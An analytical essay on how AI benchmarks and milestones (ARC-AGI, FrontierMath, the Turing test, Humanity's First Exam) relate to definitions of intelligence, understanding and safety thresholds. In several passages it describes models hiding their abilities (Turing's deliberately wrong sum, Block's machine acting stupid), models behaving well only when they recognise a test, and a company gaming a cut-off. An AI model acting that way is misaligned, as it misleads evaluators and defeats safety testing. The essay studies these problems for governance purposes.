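Language models' best score on ARC-AGI rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Chollet called this jump "surprising and important", but wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that he didn't think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. In another comment quoted by Willison, he called the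 benchmark "the simplest, most basic assessment of fluid intelligence possible" and doubted that people appreciated how simple it was.

Chollet had also made a testable prediction, which counts against reading this as a demotion after the fact. He wrote in December 2024 that o3 might score under 30% on the second version of ARC-AGI, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. Version 2 came out in March 2025. A month later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that the publicly released o3 scored up to 53% on version 1 and no more than 3% on version 2. Chollet was right about o3, but his prediction about people looks less certain. Ordinary people averaged 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025), although at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts.

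Version 3 followed in March 2026. It replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the goal as well as reach it. The best models scored under 1% when it launched. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% that September.

| System | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | 5% | – | – |
| o3 preview, December 2024 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with more computing | – | – |
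| o3 as released, April 2025 | 41–53% | 3% or less | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |

Astra has two scores on version 3 because ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested it with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness carried forward only the notes Astra selected, while the other preserved its reasoning between requests. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the higher score to the harness and also reports revisions to five metrics after the launch.

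The right score depends on what someone wants to know. The lower score gives a fairer comparison between models that all work under the same restriction. A safety tester would use the second harness because they need to elicit a model's best performance. That harness also reduced the cost of completing the test from $26,000 to $19,000.

The foundation accepted that Astra had beaten its human baseline for efficiency, since the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It also wrote that its benchmarks "must advance" as AI does. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but said it did not prove AGI, despite the test's name.

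Chollet and his colleagues can fairly reply that they never promised a fixed criterion for AGI. *ARC-AGI-2 overview with François Chollet* (2025) described the benchmarks as measures of gradual progress and denied that a high score would make a system an AGI. But because the series exists to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, it needs a new version whenever that gap closes, so no single version could have served as a fixed criterion.

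The foundation did keep one threshold fixed, the score needed to win prize money. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that four teams passed 85% on version 2 in the 2026 competition and shared $150,000. The best team scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

### Research mathematics

Newell and Simon also predicted in 1958 that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, which had been open since the 1930s. The *New York Times* used the phrase "flash of reasoning power" in its headline, but few people outside mathematics and logic remember the proof.

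In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished math problems. The best models solved under 2% of them, and the mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems to remain too hard for AI for at least several years. Epoch later added a harder level, Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it in September 2026, less than two years after Tao's forecast.

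On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Because a computer can check the proof, sceptics can't blame gullible judges, as they could with the Turing test, and can dispute only what the proof shows about the system that found it.

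Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said in a January 2025 podcast interview that AI still lacked the ability to invent conjectures, as opposed to proving existing ones, and asked whether a system could come up with a new Riemann hypothesis. So if Hassabis now says that the proof doesn't amount to general intelligence, he will be applying a requirement he stated beforehand. It's less clear how anyone would apply that requirement, because although a computer can check a proof, mathematicians may need decades to find out whether a conjecture is deep.

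*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) appeared four days after the proof. Its introduction mentions Alpöge's work, then immediately turns to simple tasks that the same kind of model gets wrong. The timing makes this look like another case of the AI effect, but the researchers had already chosen their starting questions in May and June.

### Retreat, poor tests or different people

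If people raise the bar for intelligence to protect their pride, we should find the same person raising it after a machine clears it, for no reason except the machine's success. There is surprisingly little of this in these cases. Hofstadter clearly reversed himself about chess, but he had a reason, and Deep Blue's design supports it. In 2023 he changed his mind in the other direction, saying in an interview that language models had made some of his core beliefs collapse and that he found this traumatic. He wouldn't have said so if he only wanted to defend human uniqueness.

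Still, famous people who speak on the record are a poor sample, and their quotations rarely reveal their motives. It would be better evidence of motive if critics looked for flaws in the tests that machines pass but accepted the ones that machines fail. With version 3 of ARC-AGI, at least, critics objected while models were still failing. They complained that the benchmark compared models with the second-best person on each game instead of an average one, and that it squared the ratio of steps, so a model that took 100 steps where the person took 10 would get (10/100)², or 1%. Chollet replied that the formula came from robotics and was meant to discount brute force.

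The idea that people learned a test was a poor proxy for intelligence explains the changes after chess and the Turing test well. It also fits o3's fall from 53% to 3% between two versions of the same benchmark, which suggests that the first score was a poor guide to performance on slightly harder puzzles. But this explanation gets weaker each time someone uses it. With the better harness, Astra scores at least 95% on all three versions, and anyone who claims that a fourth will measure something the first three missed should have to give evidence.

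Much of the rest of the apparent retreat arises because developers and journalists tend to make hopeful claims before a milestone, while sceptics play down the result afterwards. A reader who treats these groups as a single speaker will see a retreat that no individual made. Marcus held the same view in 2016 and 2026, and philosophers doubted the Turing test decades before any machine passed it.

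A dated, written commitment would settle many of these arguments. At the end of 2024, Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet about ten tasks. On the day of Astra's release, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. One task is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, which is close to what ARC-AGI version 3 measures. Someone still has to judge the results against a fixed list, but the argument is confined to whether a system has done a particular task.

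### Lowering the bar

People also lower the standard for machine intelligence. In 2014 the organisers of a contest at the Royal Society announced that a chatbot had passed the Turing test after it convinced a third of the judges that it was a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. They treated Turing's forecast that machines would one day fool about 30% of interrogators as a pass mark, though he hadn't offered it as one. By the 30% standard, GPT-4.5 passed even when it wasn't playing a teenager.

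Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AI researchers used to redraw the boundary between machines and people after each advance to keep the two apart, whereas the leading companies now try to erase it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that "We got AGI when we started to have language". He considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models barely articulate but general. His employer sells such models, but he had published the argument with the computer scientist Peter Norvig in 2023, so he didn't lower his standard for AGI to fit Astra.

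At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a much looser claim. He said it was not unreasonable to believe that the AGI era had begun, and that people might someday look back on Astra as its beginning. It's hard to think of a test result that would prove him wrong. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that OpenAI didn't formally declare that it had built AGI.

Two pioneers of AGI research disagreed with the companies. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading. Ben Goertzel had used Astra and found that it lacked a creative spark and did only what he could do himself, though faster. Both men have spent much of their careers trying to build thinking machines, so their disagreement is unlikely to come from a wish to see machines as inferior to people.

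### Easy for people, hard for AI

Chollet offered a more general criterion in December 2024. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". Humanity's First Exam is a good test of this criterion because Kelly and colleagues at Google set out to create such tasks. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

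The exam has 544 questions in groups of four, each with a starting question and three close variants. A starting question had to be simple to explain, solvable with common sense or ordinary perception, and absurd for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. Kelly and colleagues then tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The top consistency score was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

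Whether Chollet's criterion is met depends on what "hard" means. If a hard task is one that a model usually fails, these tasks aren't hard, and people who tried to write hard ones mostly failed to do so for the best models of November 2026. People can still create hard tasks if "hard" means that a model can't be trusted to get them right every time, especially tasks with pictures, since errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers.

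The second reading needs some care, because random slips could roughly account for a fall from 97% to the high eighties. A person who gets 97% of easy questions right and slips at random will answer four in a row correctly about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). People make mistakes on simple tasks too, such as losing their place when they count mugs. Kelly and colleagues also kept only starting questions that some model had already got wrong, so the exam is a poor measure of how often models fail at simple tasks in general. This doesn't matter for Chollet's purpose, because he asked whether such tasks can exist, not how common they are.

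By the strict reading, AGI hadn't arrived by November 2026, and it may not arrive for a long time, since a single picture puzzle that AI can't solve is enough to postpone it. This would make the criterion a bad trigger for safeguards. OpenAI reported in September that Astra, without its safeguards, could use previously unknown flaws to run code of its choice in well-defended web browsers. Two months later, Astra's successor still couldn't answer every easy question reliably, so a law that applied only to models that could do so would not have covered Astra.

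### Whether any safety rule changed

There is no evidence that any of these redefinitions changed a safety rule. There was little to change after the chess and Go milestones, because no AI company had a frontier safety policy in 1997 or 2016. The lack of evidence means less for the later milestones, because nobody seems to have studied the question and it would be difficult to trace whether talk of "mere" pattern-matching or of an "AGI era" influenced the people who write the rules.

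Astra's release is the best-documented case. Astra needed safeguards because of its Critical rating for cybersecurity, and it would have needed them whether ARC Prize had published a score of 62.7% or 99.9%.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that models might have seen those flaws in training, so it replaced the test with a version built from flaws less than three months old. Astra's score fell to 39.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. This was the same kind of correction that critics of the chess test made. The threshold stayed the same because it concerns attacks on well-defended systems, and OpenAI had only found a better way to test for them.

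## Definitions based on observed behaviour

A behavioural definition is only as good as its test, as Astra's two ExploitBench scores show. But people can use one without agreeing about what goes on inside the system, which was already its attraction when Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950.

### Turing's substitution

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" and declined to define its terms. He argued that taking the meaning of "think" from common usage would mean settling the question with something like a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. He replaced the question with one about a party game. A man and a woman, both out of sight, answer an interrogator's typed questions. The interrogator tries to work out which of them is the woman, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked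 whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

Turing forecast in 1950 that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling machine from human after five minutes. Language models have since beaten that mark, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates this empirical question from the conceptual question of whether such a machine thinks to any degree. Turing considered the original question, whether machines can think, "too meaningless to deserve discussion", though he admitted that opinions would differ about whether his test was a suitable replacement. He also accepted that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would do badly in the test, so a failure might not show that a machine can't think, although a pass was supposed to be some evidence that it can.

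Miłkowski (2022), in *Turing's Conceptual Engineering*, thinks Turing meant the imitation game mainly to persuade people that a machine could conceivably think, so that researchers could get on with building a theory of intelligence. The game could do that even if no machine ever passed. Many readers have instead taken it as an operational definition, on which a concept applies whenever a particular measuring procedure gives a particular result. Turing said explicitly that he didn't want to define thinking. In 1937 he had replaced the loose idea of computability with an exact mathematical one, an explication in Carnap's sense, but in 1950 he had no comparable theory of intelligence.

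Miłkowski also used language software to analyse about 185,000 words of Turing's writing and found that "test" and "example" were the terms Turing used most like "definition". He concludes that the game comes very close to an operational definition, though this wasn't its main purpose. The evidence from word use is weak because the collection is small, as he concedes. In a report published by the journal, a reviewer of Miłkowski's first draft asked what the notion of intelligence had been before Turing and how exactly Turing changed it. The question is fair, because Turing offered a new game without giving a new rule for using the word.

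*An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022) starts from Turing's remark that intelligence is an "emotional" concept, and argues that whether a machine counts as intelligent depends partly on how people respond to it. Turing wrote that someone who had found out the rules behind a machine's behaviour would be little tempted to see it as intelligent. If he was right, the AI effect is a normal feature of the concept rather than a mistake. Such a concept would be useless in a threshold, because a model could stop qualifying once its engineers understood it, without becoming any less dangerous.

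The operational reading is a problem for rule-makers because it makes the test infallible by definition. Nobody can sensibly ask whether a system that passed really has the ability, or whether one that failed did so for an irrelevant reason. A legislator who defines a dangerous model as one that scores above 80% has adopted this kind of definition, perhaps without meaning to.

### Block's look-up machine

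In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block tried to show that no behaviour, however impressive, is enough for intelligence. He first improved the definition he was attacking. Judges can be gullible, so he assumed that a "sensible" reply could somehow be defined without relying on a judge. A system might be able to reply sensibly but not be inclined to, so he required only the capacity. Under the improved definition, intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

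1. Choose a length for the test, say an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite.
2. An enormous team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. To keep the personality consistent, they might write what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.
3. The machine stores the list. When the judge types a remark, it finds the conversations that begin with that remark, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the judge's second remark, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and it carries on in this way.
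4. The machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge might type, so it meets the definition.
5. But it only looks things up. Block wrote that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and any wit in its replies is the programmers' own.
6. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not sufficient for intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

Block ruled out only one way of producing replies, so he would still call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours. He couldn't say much about the right way, beyond a certain "richness" of information processing. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, denies even this narrow conclusion and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

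The list would be very long. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The programmers could save space by storing only one reply to each remark, so that only the judge's 50 sentences vary, but that still leaves (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) cites a physics estimate that the universe can store about 10¹²⁰ bits. Even the shorter list would have that many branches by the judge's eighth remark, since (10¹⁵)⁸ = 10¹²⁰.

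Shieber used the information content of English, rather than a count of sentences, to calculate that less than a minute of unrestricted talk, about 140 words, would be enough to detect a machine that relied on memorised replies. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) shortened the estimate by allowing for the time that communication takes. His 2015 blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, gives the limit as a few seconds.

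Block had expected this objection. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Shieber accepts this, but argues that in the actual universe a system that passes a long, unrestricted test is almost certainly not reciting memorised replies. That is a claim about evidence, so the two men can both be right. But Shieber's calculation doesn't exclude a system that combines a modest store of memorised replies with some general tricks. Block also suggested such a system, and it is much closer to what people suspect language models are.

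### Whether a regulator should care

Suppose a machine like Block's stores correct advice for every question a novice might ask while making a pathogen. The novice succeeds, and the victims are harmed just as much as if the machine were intelligent. A rule about misuse can therefore ignore Block's conclusion that the machine is not intelligent, at least when the test covers everything the novice might ask.

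Block's hypothetical machine has a stored reply for every situation, so its test results perfectly predict what it will do later. No real test predicts a model's behaviour this well, partly because the model may have memorised answers to the test and little else. Testers also can't stage some of the situations in which people fear harm, such as a model having real control over a company's computers, and a model that recognises tests could behave well only during them. In these cases, knowing how a system produces its behaviour helps to predict what it will do next.

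Shieber's argument shows how much we can infer from a sample without that knowledge. Say we want to know whether a system can answer at least half of all the questions in some large field. We draw 100 at random, and it answers 75 correctly. If it could answer fewer than half of all the questions, its chance of doing this well would be at most about 1 in 500. For 750 correct out of 1,000, the chance would be at most about 1 in 10²⁷.

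The calculation works however the system gets its answers, as long as the questions are random and the system doesn't know them in advance. Someone who reads the transcript afterwards can't check either condition. Shieber compares this to a rigged demonstration, where the presenter sticks to topics the system handles well. The only way to be sure is to ask the questions yourself, so regulators have good reason to want their own testers, not just a company's published scores.

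### Construct validity

The usual behavioural tests for AI models are benchmarks. Researchers judge them by their construct validity, an idea that comes from psychologists' tests of things like personality. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* explains that an ability is a "construct" because nobody can measure it directly, the way they can measure a person's height.

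Testers can check construct validity by asking whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability (content validity), whether they resemble the real setting (ecological validity), and whether the scores predict how a system will perform later (predictive validity). Predictive validity matters most for a risk threshold. A written quiz on network security might cover every relevant topic and still poorly predict whether a model can break into a network.

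Bean and colleagues started their review of benchmarks with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts then read those and kept 445. When two reviewers read the same article, they agreed only moderately (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so the review's percentages are approximate.

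Besides the contested definitions and the shortage of real-world tasks, the reviewers found weak sampling. In 12.3% of cases, researchers took all their questions from datasets that were easy to get, and in another 27.0% they took some. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators, where the setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A high score on it doesn't show that a model can handle harder arithmetic. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

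### Contamination and saturation

Contamination happens when test questions, or very similar ones, get into a model's training data. Bean and colleagues expect it even when developers act in good faith. A slower form occurs when researchers spend years keeping whichever techniques raise the score on one popular test, so that their methods come to fit that test even if no model has seen its questions.

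Their worked example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but models did significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions had leaked into the models' training data. They recommend that test-makers hold back some questions and include a "canary", a distinctive string of text that makes leaked copies easier to find. Test-makers can also use a program to generate new questions. Checking that several benchmarks agree doesn't help much, since they may all have leaked.

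A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores have reached a ceiling and the differences between them are too small to be statistically meaningful. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses a saturation index based on the top five models' scores, where 0.9 or more counts as very high. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) investigates possible causes of saturation, including English-only questions and questions written to a template.

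Saturation is a problem for thresholds because an easy test is most useful while models fail it. If a model can't do a beginner's exercise, even after serious elicitation, it probably can't do an expert's work. Once every new model scores 97%, evaluators can no longer use the test to rule out expert-level ability, or to tell which models have gone far beyond it. Anthropic's tests of autonomous research ran into this problem. A company can switch to a harder test, but it then has to work out what score on the new test corresponds to the old threshold.

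### Performance and competence

Linguists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky held that people have the capacity to understand sentences of any length, although boredom, poor memory and a finite lifespan limit their performance.

A system can perform well without the competence. ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, picked out keywords such as "father" and answered with a stock line about fathers, yet its creator's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block's own example is a man named Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves to the other. His games are brilliant, and he may know nothing about chess. (If Jones can always find two grandmasters, though, anyone who bets against him should treat him as a strong player. Whether borrowed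 ability counts depends on whether the system will still be able to borrow it.)

Systems also fail at things they can do. In Bean and colleagues' review, 21.1% of the benchmarks required answers in a specific format, which can itself be hard for a model. Block imagined an intelligent machine that acts stupid because it believes acting intelligently is against its interests. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the witness takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gives 105,621, which is 100 too low. The error was probably deliberate, because quick and perfect arithmetic would reveal that the witness was a machine. Turing's game can therefore reward a machine for hiding its abilities, which is a flaw in a safety test.

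Models sometimes have abilities that they rarely show. Bean and colleagues mention an experiment in which the highest scores came from answers that the models were unlikely to give, so the models could do the tasks but usually failed. Suppose a model finds a working cyberattack in 2% of attempts. A tester who tries once will most likely record a failure, but an attacker who tries 100 times and can tell when an attack has worked has about an 87% chance of success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

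Block's account of capacity helps explain elicitation. He described a disposition as a list of statements of the form "given this input, the system gives that output". A capacity adds a condition about the system's internal state, such as "if it wanted to answer". Testers who train away a model's refusals change that internal state to see what the model then does. The more such conditions a rule specifies, the closer its behavioural definition comes to a capability-based one.

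### Cut-offs that trigger wrongly

Despite these problems, behavioural definitions suit governance in some ways that the alternatives don't. A regulator can publish the test procedure with some sample questions, keeping the rest secret to limit contamination, and a rival laboratory can repeat the procedure. The regulator can also apply the same test to a new kind of system before anyone understands how it works. Courts don't have to interpret terms such as Block's "richness".

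Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable thought that existing benchmarks were poorly suited to assessing strategic risk. The resulting report suggests operational thresholds, such as the ability to automate research and development, in place of "static academic benchmarks". This change would probably improve ecological validity, but the new threshold would still need a behavioural test, because someone would have to watch a system do research and decide how well it did.

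A fixed cut-off is the riskiest way to use such a test. In a hypothetical case, a law requires safeguards for any model that scores at least 80 on a 100-question exam, and models are in fact dangerous if they can answer 80% of new questions on the subject.

| What goes wrong | Share of new questions the model can answer | Exam score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model saw 60 of the 100 questions in training | 60% | 60 + (0.6 × 40) = 84 | Triggers too early |
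| The model botches the answer format 15% of the time | 90% | 0.85 × 90 = 76.5, on average | Usually fails to trigger |
| Ordinary luck with the choice of questions | 82% | Below 80 about one time in four | May fail to trigger |

A company could exploit the luck in the last row by running the exam five times with fresh questions and reporting only the lowest score. It would then have about a 76% chance (1 − 0.75⁵) of getting a dangerous model under the line.

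Lowering the cut-off to 75 would usually catch the model that makes formatting errors. But a model that had seen the same 60 questions and could answer only 40% of new ones would score 60 + (0.4 × 40) = 76, so it would also exceed the cut-off. To distinguish the two models, the regulator would have to replace the leaked questions and let models correct their formatting.

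## Definitions based on inner workings: understanding and awareness

Functional definitions depend on what happens inside a system. They are appealing because a regulator who could look inside two models might be able to tell which one memorised its answers and which one worked them out, without needing new exam questions. People most often want to define "understanding" and "awareness" this way. One threshold in Google DeepMind's frontier safety policy depends on a form of awareness, but none depends on understanding.

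### Functionalism

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its role in a system, meaning its causes and effects. For example, wet windows and weather forecasts cause the belief that it is raining, and that belief, together with a wish to stay dry, makes someone pick up an umbrella. On this view, anything with the right causes and effects is that belief, whether it consists of neurons or silicon. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, who developed the idea in the 1960s, thought an octopus could be in pain even though its brain is very unlike ours.

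For a functionalist, behaviour alone doesn't show what mental state someone is in. A good actor can behave exactly like someone in pain, and a stoic can hide pain completely. Similarly, Ned Block's look-up machine stores a sensible reply to every possible remark, but a functionalist would say it has no beliefs because nothing in it does the job of a belief.

Someone still has to decide how detailed the definition should be. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block called a definition "chauvinist" if it is modelled so closely on people that it excludes other creatures with minds, and "liberal" if it is so loose that it includes things without minds. A threshold based on a chauvinist definition of chemical understanding would miss a dangerous model that reasons about molecules in an unfamiliar way, while one based on a liberal definition would also flag a search engine for textbooks.

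### Searle's room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that running the right program is not enough for understanding. Programs of the time could answer questions about short stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger had eaten it. Some researchers said these programs understood the stories.

Searle imagined himself locked in a room where people outside pass him questions in Chinese, which he can't read. An English rulebook tells him which shapes to send back in response to the ones he receives, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. By following the rulebook, he does everything a computer running a program does, but he still understands no Chinese. He concluded that understanding can't consist of running a program. His conclusion goes further than that of Block, who thought the right kind of inner processing could make a machine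 intelligent.

The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and still wouldn't know what any of the symbols meant.

The argument depends heavily on our intuition about the man, but modern programs are so large that it is hard to trust our intuition about what the process understands. A model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce a word or part of one. A man doing one operation per second would need more than 6,000 years.

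### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), but theirs has testable consequences. They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes excellent at predicting each person's replies. One day it cuts the cable and takes one person's place in the conversation.

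The octopus can handle small talk, but Bender and Koller expected it to fail when a bear attacks one of the islanders, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never encountered a stick or a bear, so it can't work out what would help. They define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker wants to communicate, and conclude that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. In an appendix, they gave the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it replied with nonsense.

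Later models give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller could reply that the training text contains plenty of such advice, or that developers now also train models on images and on people's ratings of their answers, neither of which the octopus had. Both replies are fair, but they make the argument much less useful for predicting what a model will fail to do.

An experiment with the board game Othello challenges it more directly. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves, without showing it the board or the rules. They could read the state of the board from the model's activations, the numbers that pass through a network as it works. When they changed those numbers to represent a different position, the model's next moves changed to suit that position. The model had learned something that worked like a picture of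 the board from text-like data alone. But an Othello board has only 64 squares, so this doesn't show that a model of ordinary language has an equally good picture of a laboratory.

### A divided field

Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer surveyed the argument in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (2023). They cited a 2022 poll in which 480 language researchers split 51% to 49% on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense".

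Sceptics point to models that succeed by a shortcut. Mitchell and Krakauer discuss a model called BERT, which came close to human performance on a test of arguments. Researchers found that it relied on words such as "not", which appeared more often in correct answers. When they rebalanced the test to remove these clues, BERT's score fell to about chance. Believers argue that no single shortcut could explain the breadth of what newer models can do.

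Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that there may be several kinds of understanding. People understand through compact concepts and ideas about causes, whereas models may rely on statistical patterns too large for a person to hold in mind. Each kind may suit different problems. If so, it is less urgent to decide whether models "really" understand, but testers would need to find out which problems each kind can handle.

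### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tried to measure the gap between passing a test and understanding its subject. They start from the idea that exams work for people because a person can misunderstand a concept such as the haiku in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a handful of questions will expose the mistake.

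They define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant piece of text valid (1) or invalid (0), and call the correct one *f*\*. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions that a person can answer entirely correctly only if their interpretation is *f*\*. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people never do, a model may answer every keystone question correctly and still have the wrong *f*. They call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages said to have impressed a Russian empress.

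The experiment tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Each model defined a concept, and the definition served as the keystone. The model then judged whether examples fitted the concept, produced its own examples, and edited others so that they would or wouldn't fit. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the generation questions and 40% of the editing questions.

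Mancoridis and colleagues reported a failure rate of 0.55 for judging examples, on a scale where guessing would score 1, so the models got about 27% of these questions wrong. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, had the lowest scaled rate, 0.47, but tied for worst at editing.

In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, writes a verse that doesn't follow it, and then recognises that the words don't rhyme. The paper calls this combination irreconcilable with any answer a human would give, which seems too strong. Someone learning French can state the rule for the subjunctive, break it in the next sentence and then notice the mistake. The framework also assumes that people who can define a concept can use it, which many teachers would dispute.

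These percentages describe models that developers have since replaced. Humanity's First Exam is the closest comparison among newer tests because it includes close variants of each question. The best models of November 2026 scored 10 to 12 percentage points lower for consistency than on a single try. That gap is much smaller than 40%, but the questions are also easier.

### Towers of disks

A second experiment from 2025 concerned reasoning. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave models four puzzles that they could make steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

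The Apple team compared models that write out their reasoning with similar models that don't. The plain models did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on those of medium difficulty. Both kinds solved almost none of the hardest puzzles. As the puzzles approached that level of difficulty, the reasoning models also began to write less, even though they had room for more. Giving them the solution method hardly helped, which surprised the researchers because the models then only had to follow instructions.

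Alex Lawsen soon published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he had begun partly as a joke and which named Claude as a co-author. He objected that the Apple team had marked models down for failing to solve some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution, and that the longest Hanoi solutions wouldn't fit within the models' output limits. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, and a model may have room for only 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words). When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves, the models wrote one.

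The first objection is correct. The second explains only some of the failures, because models were already failing at ten disks, which take only 1,023 moves and should fit within the output limit. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Models still struggled at about eight disks, even when they could work in stages, but they easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers once the tests used only solvable puzzles.

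Small errors can also add up to what looks like a collapse. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, has a 36% chance of completing ten disks (0.999¹⁰²³) and practically no chance of completing fifteen. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues got round this by giving each model call a single move to make and having several calls vote on it. Their system completed 20 disks, which took 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They had supplied the strategy, so the system only showed that it could carry it out. Still, this was enough to disprove, within six months and without a better model, any conclusion from the Apple results that such models couldn't carry out long plans.

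### Whether misuse requires understanding

If a safety policy applied only to models that "understand chemistry", whoever applied it would have to settle much of this argument before deciding whether a model was covered. As with Block's machine, the answer would make no difference to the victims. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists "scientific understanding" among the general abilities that assessors should evaluate, but its threshold for chemical and biological weapons depends only on how much a model adds to what people could do without generative AI.

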